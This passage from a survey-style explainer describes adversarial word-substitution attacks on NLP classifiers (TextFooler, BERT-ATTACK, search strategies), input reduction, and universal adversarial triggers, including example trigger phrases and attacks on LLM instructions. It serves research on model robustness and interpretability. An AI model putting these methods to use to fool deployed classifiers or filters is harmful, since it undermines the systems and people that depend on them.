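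Jin and colleagues also asked people to rate 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI examples. For grammar, the altered MR sentences scored 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The altered SNLI examples scored 4.27, compared with 4.50. The raters' labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. On a scale where "similar" counts as 1 and "ambiguous" as a half, the altered texts scored 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI for similarity to the originals. The altered MR sentences came from the attack on the LSTM, so these ratings don't cover the texts that fooled BERT on reviews or news.

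### BERT-ATTACK

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list, without regard to the surrounding sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by using one copy of BERT to find replacements for an attack on another. It ranks words almost as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs the original sentence once through a BERT that was not fine-tuned for the task and takes the most likely words at each position as candidate replacements. The sentence stays unmasked during this step because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model could just as easily predict "dog". BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

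Li and colleagues report that BERT-ATTACK lowered accuracy on Yelp to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per text. They report that TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words, with 743 queries. On IMDB, BERT-ATTACK lowered accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries, and TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% with 1,134.

Part of this advantage disappeared when *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) reran both attacks in a common software framework. Against BERT on IMDB, the two had nearly equal success rates (88.7% for BERT-ATTACK and 88.8% for TextFooler), and BERT-ATTACK changed more of the words, 5.7% compared with 3.8%. On MR, it changed fewer, 15.3% compared with 20.9%. The settings probably differed between the two papers, a common problem when comparing these attacks. A new attack usually changes both its search method and the replacements it allows, so a better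 score could come from either.

### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. These figures suggest that ranking is essential when the share of changed words is fixed, since an attack in random order mostly changes words that hardly matter. The test doesn't show what would happen if the attack could carry on to the other words.

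*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods using the same candidate replacements and the same filters. Each method could change each word once, with no limit on queries. The tests covered three datasets and three sources of replacements: neighbours in the embeddings that TextFooler uses, and the word databases HowNet and WordNet. Averaging the paper's nine results against BERT gives a success rate of 50.5% when words are ranked by deletion and 47.0% when they are taken in random order. The largest gap was 20 points, on Yelp with HowNet, and several were below one point.

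The two experiments are compatible because ranking mainly reduces the number of changes an attack needs. It adds much less to the chance of success when the attacker can change as many words as necessary. Fewer changes matter because each extra one makes the attack easier to notice and more likely to alter the text's meaning. Yoo and colleagues also used stricter similarity filters than TextFooler's, so the gap might be wider with the original filters.

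More thorough methods have an enormous number of possible texts to search. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 ways to alter it. A 20-word sentence with five replacements per word can be altered in about 3.7 quadrillion ways. Greedy search tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats the process on the altered text. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts each round, here eight. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm search each maintain 60 altered texts and repeatedly change and combine them.

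The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
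| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm search | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Particle swarm search succeeds most often on Yelp, but needs more than 100 times as many queries as ranking. The number of queries grows linearly with text length for ranking and quadratically for greedy and beam search. This difference in growth matters little on short texts. On MR with WordNet, beam search succeeded on 65.8% of sentences with 303 queries, while ranking succeeded on 54.0% with 40. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when queries are limited, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

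They also fixed the number of queries. On Yelp and MR, ranking reached fairly high success rates with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the query budget grew. Deletion ranking uses one query per word before it changes anything, so it beat random order at all but the smallest budgets. On SNLI, where the sentences are short, the benefit of ranking didn't make up for those initial queries.

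The source of the replacements mattered more than the search method. With the same deletion ranking, attacks succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews using embedding neighbours and 91.9% using HowNet. The filters also differed somewhat between the sources, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the word lists.

### Better rankings

Ranking by deletion ignores which replacements are available. PWWS, one of the rankings that Yoo and colleagues tested, takes them into account. It hides each word, records the change in confidence, and multiplies that change by the most damage any available replacement for the word can cause. On MR with HowNet, this raised the success rate against BERT from 53.6% to 73.6%, but it also raised the number of queries from 59 to 205. Plain greedy search did better still, reaching 78.6% with 214 queries. PWWS has to try the replacements to measure their effect, which removes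 most of the reduction in queries that ranking was meant to bring.

A white-box attacker can rank words by gradient norm without these queries. In 12 of 15 comparisons, however, ranking words by deleting or hiding them worked at least as well. Against BERT on SNLI with HowNet, attacks using the gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of examples, compared with 82.6% for random order. This may be because the available synonyms did not lie in the direction of the gradient.

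Another way to save queries is to learn from earlier attacks. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) trained a logistic regression to predict from the words in a query whether it would fool the classifier. The attack ranks the words in the next text by their weights in this regression. It also records which direction in the embedding space lowered the classifier's confidence most, and tries synonyms in that direction first.

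On 1,000 IMDB reviews, these two changes reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 404 per text, with almost the same accuracy after the attack (13.4% against 13.6%). Most of the saving came from the learned ranking, which reduced the queries to 430 by itself, although the attack then changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%. The learned score measures how often a word has helped fool this classifier across many texts, so an attacker with only one text to alter couldn't use it. Unlike an attribution, it doesn't directly measure the word's role in the current text.

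All of these attacks need confidence scores, which many commercial services don't return. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ranks positions without them. It first replaces random words until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. From there it tries further substitutions and counts how often each position appears among the changes that produced a wrong label. A new candidate is more likely to be worth a query if it changes positions with high counts. The rule for accepting candidates is partly random, and the attack can change the same position again, so an early bad choice doesn't block later choices as it can in TextFooler.

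Attention weights can also help rank words. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) ranks words for its attack by adding each word's average attention weight to its deletion score. On two datasets, this sum guided the attack better than either score alone. The result is compatible with Bastings and Filippova's advice against reading attention as importance. An attacker can test each suggested word on the victim model, so even a ranking with many errors can be useful.

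In one of their examples, the question is who ruled the Duchy of Normandy, and the passage mentions Richard I of Normandy. When the attack changes "Richard" to "William", the model's answer changes from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". This raises a more basic problem, because the altered passage names William I and the model may simply be following it.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

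Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that many reported successes have this defect. They examined texts from TextFooler and from the genetic attack behind the "terrible" and "horrific" film review. Human judges rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum for an acceptable attack.

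An automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered MR sentences correctly identified which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These ratings seem hard to reconcile with the 0.91 for similarity that Jin and colleagues reported. But the samples differ, since the earlier MR ratings covered texts that fooled the LSTM. The raters were also asked a different question, and Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Jin and colleagues had found such errors themselves, as when TextFooler turned "a kid is running" into "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat.

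An altered text can lose some of its meaning and still be adversarial, as long as a reader would give it the original label. Two of TextFooler's alterations, both of which changed BERT's label from positive to negative, differ in this respect. One changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English but hardly negative. The other changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a reader might well label negative too.

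Neither paper counts how many of the successful attacks on BERT with reviews are of each kind. Morris and colleagues asked people about meaning, not labels. Jin and colleagues asked for labels, and their 92% agreement on MR is the best evidence that most altered reviews keep their sentiment, but those reviews were again altered to attack the LSTM, not BERT.

Morris and colleagues then reran the attack with stricter constraints. They kept TextFooler's search, added the grammar checker, and raised two similarity thresholds, which they chose with the help of human judges. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement rose to 0.9, from a value they give as 0.5 (Jin and colleagues' paper says 0.7), and the minimum similarity between sentences rose to 0.98. The new texts scored 4.06 for meaning on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and judges could tell them from real sentences only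 58.8% of the time.

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's filters | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs from varied sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on loose replacements. Of the three filters, the similarity threshold for single words reduced the success rate most. With all three in place, the success rate on IMDB was 13.9%. Removing only the word threshold raised it back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing only the sentence threshold and 15.0% for removing only the grammar checker.

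The stricter rates probably underestimate how often a valid attack exists. A threshold of 0.9 also rejects good replacements whose embeddings lie further apart, and Morris and colleagues note that some attackers could work with looser rules. For example, people who share an illegal copy of a document don't mind odd wording. Their search can also miss valid attacks, although a genetic algorithm that used over 100 times as many queries raised success on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict filters. Even so, BERT sometimes fails on a trivial change that passes every filter. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

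The two papers also differ on whether the altered texts are useful as training data. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training set, which raised its accuracy under a new attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR, averaging over five training runs, and found no significant change in robustness from either TextFooler's 7,382 examples or the 825 that passed the stricter filters.

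### Larger language models

When a model follows instructions, an attacker can change the instruction as well as the text to be classified. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK to replace words in instructions, such as a request to classify a review, and left the reviews unchanged. They tested six models on 13 datasets. TextFooler's changes lowered performance by 31% on average and BERT-ATTACK's by 33%, more than typing errors or irrelevant added sentences did.

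Averaged over all seven types of attack, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna-13B and 51% for Llama 2 13B, but by 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, since Flan-T5-large, with under a billion parameters, lost only 13%. The GPT-4 figure is too favourable to compare directly, because Zhu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the attacks on it and used instructions built to fool ChatGPT instead. Word substitutions often transfer poorly between models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the two older networks still had 84% and 85% accuracy on the IMDB reviews that fooled BERT.

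Later attacks on larger models are moving away from ranking words and replacing them with synonyms. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write the adversarial texts, without a separate ranking or synonym list. It tests them on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks, and reports that they also fool models that weren't used in the attack. LBA still replaces single words, and Guo and colleagues report that it beat earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Because this result compares attacks, it doesn't establish that GPT-4o is as easy to fool as BERT was. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to the models of 2026.

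It is also unclear in these tests whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Guo and colleagues used a language model to assess meaning and readability, and LBA's texts did better than those of earlier attacks, but this doesn't show that a reader would give them the original label. Checking that probably matters more for a capable model than it did for BERT, because a more accurate model is more likely to have changed its label because the text's meaning changed.

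## Input reduction: removing the words that seem not to matter

Input reduction deletes the words that matter least to a model's decision, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays the same, whereas TextFooler tries to change a classifier's decision, starting with the most important words. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction to test whether the remaining words are the ones a reader would call important, and found that often they were not. Given a passage on Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

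### How the reduction works

Input reduction scores each word by leave-one-out, which measures how much the model's confidence in its original prediction drops when that word is removed. The method deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the remaining words and repeats, stopping when the next deletion would change the prediction. Feng and colleagues approximated the scores with gradient times embedding and report that this selected the same words for deletion as the full calculation.

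This rule makes the rise in confidence less surprising. At every step the method deletes the word whose removal leaves the model's confidence highest, so it favours fragments on which the model is confident. Words with negative scores are deleted first, because the model is more confident without them. The Tesla example is also not typical of its dataset, where confidence fell slightly on average.

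Deleting only the lowest-scoring word at each step can reach a point where no further deletion is possible, even though a different order would have removed more words. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which considers several low-scoring words at each step and keeps several shortened versions of the text. For a text of L words, the beam width is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), which is five for texts of eight or more words and falls to one at four words.

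They tested one model on each of three datasets: VQA, SNLI and SQuAD. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and Jia and Liang also used it for AddSent. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. The shortened text averaged 2.30 words on VQA, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.27 on SQuAD.

A second SQuAD example asks "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" According to the passage, the Panthers used San Jose State's facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. "Broncos" has the lowest score, so the method deletes it first. A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model still picks Stanford, and its confidence in where the answer starts rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Four more deletions leave "Where did practice Super?", with that confidence at 0.93. Deleting "Where" as well lowers it to 0.40, but the answer stays the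 same. "Where" evidently had a large effect on the model's confidence, but it can't explain why the model chose Stanford over San Jose State.

### What readers made of the fragments

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered the full versions and another group answered the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original beside two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose between the shortened versions.

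| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

People's accuracy fell by more than half on SQuAD and on SNLI's entailment examples. Their 27.66% accuracy on the entailment examples is lower than they would get by guessing among the three labels. People's preferences were split nearly evenly in most cases, but on entailment they preferred the random version.

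The SNLI results for the other two labels are less clear. Accuracy on neutral examples hardly changed, and people still recognised 60.60% of the contradictions. Some of the reduced contradictions keep the word that conflicts with the premise. For example, when the premise describes a man in a black shirt, "the man is wearing a blue shirt" is reduced to "blue", which still makes sense as a contradiction.

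The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because the method keeps only deletions that preserve the model's answer, and Feng and colleagues did not search for deletions that preserve a person's answer. Even so, such a search would surely have kept "Broncos".

Fragments are easier to understand when a few words are enough to determine the label. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that tags names, which needed only "in downtown" to recognise a location. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied the method to a fine-tuned BERT that classifies sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service, and found most of the fragments it discussed meaningful. However, it never deleted the words naming the aspect. Feng and colleagues also report that ordinary sentiment analysis gave results similar to those on their main tasks.

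The fragments also transfer to another model. Feng and colleagues gave a different SNLI model 150 reduced inputs, fifty from each class, and it made the same prediction as the original model on 122 of them (81.3%). They don't report how often randomly shortened inputs transfer. SNLI also contains dataset artifacts, accidental links between words and labels, and both models may have learned the same ones. The figure therefore doesn't establish why the fragments transfer.

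### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues attribute the model's confidence on these fragments mainly to training. Standard training rewards a model for putting high probability on the correct label and includes no texts on which it should be uncertain. Image researchers had already found that models could confidently label pure noise, and called such inputs rubbish examples. "Did" fits that description, although it was made by deleting only a few words from a real question.

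Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the model's confidence on reduced questions. Late in training, a model can lower its loss by growing more confident without growing more accurate. But when Feng and colleagues reduced questions with saved copies of the SQuAD model from every training epoch, the early copies behaved much like the later ones. Feng and colleagues also argue that rescaling a model's confidence after training would not help, since the adjustment applies to all inputs, not just the fragments.

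Their other explanation is that the importance scores are unstable. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", deleting the unimportant word "contest" leaves "advertisement" with the highest score. Deleting "QuickBooks" as well makes "advertisement" the lowest-scoring word, so input reduction removes it next. These deletions barely changed the prediction but completely changed the importance scores. Unlike the edits in deliberate attacks on explanations, they were not chosen to change the scores.

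This can happen even when the scores are correct. Suppose a model is 0.9 confident as long as a question contains "free" or "advertisement", and 0.3 confident if it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, because either word alone keeps the confidence at 0.9. Once "free" is deleted, the score of "advertisement" rises to 0.6. Each score correctly gives the effect of one deletion, but the two zeros don't mean that the model needs neither word.

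The low score for "Broncos" is accurate, because the model gives the same answer without the word. But answering the question properly requires the name, so the attribution has exposed a fault in the model. In the invented QuickBooks example, the model may be sensible, but one number per word can't express how words work together. A heatmap can still lead people to read the numbers as separate contributions that add up.

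High confidence on a question reduced to "did" is a fault in the model. But it doesn't show that the model relied on "did" when it answered the full question, because the method rescored the words after every deletion and the final scores apply only to the shortened question.

### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the cause, training should be able to reduce it. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and fine-tuned each model to be accurate on the full texts x and uncertain on the reduced texts x̃. Fine-tuning maximised

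Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y for the text x, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible answers, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, while three equal probabilities have the maximum of about 1.10.

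| Dataset | Words left, before | Words left, after | Model accuracy, before | Model accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and their accuracy on VQA rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. On SNLI the changes were small, and accuracy on neutral examples fell by about two points.

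Longer fragments are easier to answer whatever words they contain, so the higher scores alone don't show that input reduction keeps better words after fine-tuning. The preference test is more informative because Feng and colleagues made new random versions that matched the longer fragments in length. On SQuAD, people chose the input-reduction version over the random one 62.75% of the time, up from 53.70% before fine-tuning.

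In a further control, fine-tuning the models on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remainders. Short texts alone were therefore not enough, and the models apparently had to be trained on the particular fragments that made them overconfident.

### Does the method measure its own deletions?

A common objection to input reduction is that reduced questions such as "Where did practice Super?" are unlike the whole questions the model was trained on, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handles real questions. Most tests of faithfulness face the same objection because they also delete words.

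Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. An earlier version held that no one can tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input is unusual. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is nothing to separate, because removing the words changed the output, and a model that was familiar with the shortened text would be a different model.

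Their own worry is that an explanation may not reflect what the model learned from its data, although people expect it to. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The mask never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it, and therefore the explanation, depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

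Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a shortened copy of every training text. Each copy keeps the original label and between 5% and 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on shortened ones rose by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues also used random search to find the words that would keep BERT most confident, again keeping 5% to 50% of each text. On SNLI, an ordinary BERT was 1.5 points more confident on the best selections than on the full text, while a BERT given counterfactual training was 15.4 points less confident. Much of BERT's confidence on SNLI fragments therefore depended on its not having been trained on fragments. Counterfactual training made little difference on four other datasets, but there the search always kept the question or claim whole and shortened only the document. The objection is therefore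 stronger for some tasks than for others.

Counterfactual training and the entropy repair both train the model on fragments, but they push it towards different predictions. Suppose 60% of the SNLI sentences that reduce to "sleeping" are contradictions. Counterfactual training pushes the model towards a 60% probability of contradiction, which is what the fragment supports. The entropy repair pushes it towards one third for each label, even though the word carries some information about the label.

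Other work has tried to make the altered text less strange to the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks words during fine-tuning, so that masked text is familiar to the model when an explanation is tested. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead uses a second model to write fluent replacements. By its measure, texts with erased words were often unusual for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but almost never for models fine-tuned for the task. That result is only partly reassuring, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at detecting odd text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still warns that faithfulness scores depend on how the tester removes the tokens.

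The objection matters less for the claim about the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether a model becomes unsure when a text no longer supports an answer, and testing that requires unusual text. Real users also send incomplete questions. The objection does weaken the inference from the surviving words to the reasons for the original prediction.

### Pretrained transformers

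Most of the words that survive input reduction seem to depend on something the models share, whether the data or the design, rather than on their random starting weights. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, compared the words left by ten SQuAD models that differed only in their random seeds. The average word overlap between pairs of models was 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions.

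Longpre and colleagues also found that pretraining doesn't remove the problem, even though pretrained transformers usually have more accurate confidence than the older networks Feng and colleagues studied. On six datasets, questions that averaged between 8 and 19 tokens shrank to between 1 and 3 with both of the pretrained models BERT and XLNet. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases, though the method's preference for confident fragments probably accounts for part of that figure.

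They report that shortening a SQuAD question most often left it empty, in 40% of cases. Unless they excluded empty questions from the comparison, this is hard to reconcile with their random control, in which two shortened questions matched exactly only 0.9% of the time.

The fragments also carried over between datasets. When a model trained on one dataset answered fragments made by a model trained on another, its F1 was on average 46.6% of the way from its score on randomly shortened questions to its score on full ones. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments may contain signals that are useful for answering questions, even if people can't read them. The transfer suggests that these signals aren't just quirks of a single dataset, but they could still be shortcuts that work across datasets, such as picking the most prominent person when the question contains "who". All six datasets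 ask for a span of text from a passage, and the most common surviving words on SQuAD included "what", "who" and "when".

Human readers gave exactly the right answer to 32% of BERT's fragments, compared with 17% of the randomly shortened questions and 82.3% of the full ones.

Longpre and colleagues then repeated the entropy repair on BERT, adding the penalty from the start of fine-tuning. It raised the share of fragments that people answered exactly to 43.5%. F1 on the dataset used for training fell by only 0.2 points on average, which agrees with the original finding of no real loss in accuracy, but F1 on other datasets fell by 2.7. On Jia and Liang's adversarial questions, the average fell by 0.6, although the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1. So a model whose fragments look more sensible isn't necessarily more reliable. The repair may have taught BERT to ignore some weak but genuine clues,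 which would explain the loss on other datasets, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Large language models

Prompts for general language models also contain many words the model doesn't need. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) deleted tokens from ordinary prose prompts as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. It could shorten more than 99.5% of the prompts, by 23.8 tokens on average, and the last token mattered most. Shuffling the remaining tokens almost always changed the continuation, so the model was still using their order.

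Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a worked example in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their method, based on delta debugging from software testing, tries deleting large chunks first and then smaller ones. It reruns the model after each deletion and accepts the deletion only if the formulas for two test requests stay the same. It needs no importance scores. Across six open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65.3% of the example's characters.

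The most text could be deleted with the two largest models, at 79% and 86%, but the least with a 24-billion-parameter model, at 44%. The remaining text was mainly labels, constraints and formulas, with most of the explanatory prose gone. It resembles a sensible summary more than the single word "did". However, the test used only one example, of 1,749 characters, and left the requests themselves whole, so the models never had to answer a question with its content missing.

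Shortening the question does much more harm. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) deleted whole classes of words from questions put to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing articles, prepositions and similar words lowered accuracy, and stricter deletion, down to nouns and numbers, brought it as low as single digits. The models also tended to give longer answers. With the mildest deletion, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question and produced 18 more.

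This is consistent with the earlier results. Adeyemi and colleagues deleted words by grammatical class, regardless of the effect on the answer, whereas input reduction searches for deletions that leave the answer unchanged. A model may fail on most fragments of a question and still answer a few confidently. Current chat models can also reply that a question makes no sense, which the 2018 SQuAD model could not do, so testing them for the same fault would require counting such replies as well as measuring confidence.

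Text that people can't read can still contain information a model can use. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) rewrote a set of training instructions as strings that look like gibberish to people, then fine-tuned three open models on them. The resulting models won between 47% and 52% of comparisons with models trained on the normal instructions. A model may therefore reasonably base its answer on a fragment that baffles readers, provided the fragment still contains the necessary information. The fragment of the Broncos question didn't, because the deleted name was the only word that identified the team.

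## Universal triggers: phrases that mislead a model whatever the input

Input reduction, TextFooler and AddSent each work on one text at a time. A universal trigger is a short sequence of words that an attacker can add to any input, without reading it, to push the model towards a chosen answer. Because the words never change, their success must come from something the model does across the whole dataset, so researchers have used triggers to find out which general rules a model has learned. The search for a trigger adapts HotFlip, an attack on single texts.

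### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text letter by letter. It estimates how much each possible letter swap would raise the loss, using the first-order approximation (e′ − e)·g. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because each shifts the rest of the word by one place. It uses a beam search that keeps ten versions of the text to make several changes.

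On news articles, HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time with character swaps alone. When it could also insert and delete characters, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. It was only allowed to turn words into non-words, so its changes were unlikely to give the text a new meaning. Crowdworkers labelled the original articles with a median accuracy of 87.49% and the altered versions with 85.71%.

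Training on HotFlip's examples lowered the attack's success rate to 69.32%, while training on random letter swaps lowered it only to 95.63%. Random swaps evidently miss most of the weak spots that HotFlip finds using the gradient.

HotFlip needed strict rules to keep each replacement close in meaning to the original word when attacking a classifier that reads whole words. Under those rules, it fooled the model on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. A trigger doesn't need such rules because it leaves the original text intact.

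### From one text to any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that makes the target label ỹ most likely on average over the texts x in a dataset:

minimise over t: E [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here t; x is the trigger followed by the text, and E is the average over texts. The loss L is low when the model predicts the attacker's label, so the attacker lowers it. The search has five steps:

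1. Choose a length, start with a filler such as "the the the", and put it in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient at each trigger word for every text, and average it over the batch.
3. Use the averaged gradient to score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement, and keep the best 20 to 40 for each position.
4. Run the model with these candidates and keep whichever gives the lowest actual loss.
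5. Repeat with the new trigger until it stops improving.

Averaging the gradients favours words that work on many texts. Suppose the gradient at a trigger word is (0.6, −0.2) for one review and (−0.4, −0.2) for another, so the average is (0.1, −0.2). A replacement that moves the embedding by (−1, 0) lowers the loss on one review by 0.6 but raises it on the other by 0.4, so the loss falls by 0.1 on average. A replacement that moves it by (0, 1) lowers the loss on both by 0.2, so it scores better.

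Step 4 corrects some of the errors in the straight-slope estimate. Keeping the five best sequences at each step of the search, instead of one, made the triggers much more effective for question answering but made little or no difference for classification. Searches from different random starting points reached similar losses, so a model usually has many triggers that work about equally well.

### Results on the models of 2019

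For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words in a sentiment dictionary from their search for triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would change its meaning. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduce accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with ten words.

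In SNLI, the model compares a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis. Adding one word to the start of the hypothesis was enough to mislead the model. The search for these words used two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The last column of the table shows results for a third model that the search did not use, Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words.

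| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Version with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
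| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

Adding "nobody" made Decomposable Attention label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Some of these are not clearly errors, because a reader might take "nobody" at the start of a sentence as a clumsy negation, and Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered sentences. But "championship" is not a negation, and adding it had about as large an effect.

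For SQuAD, they fixed an answer for each type of question, such as "donald trump" for "who" and "new york" for "where", and optimised the words around it. They put the whole sequence in front of the passage and counted a success only if the model returned exactly the chosen answer. They ran the search on BiDAF, a simple question-answering model, and used the other three models to test whether the triggers transferred. The figures in brackets are success rates when only the chosen answer was put in front of the passage.

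| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who | 48.3% (13.8%) | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| When | 44.0% (28.6%) | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
| Where | 46.7% (16.9%) | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |

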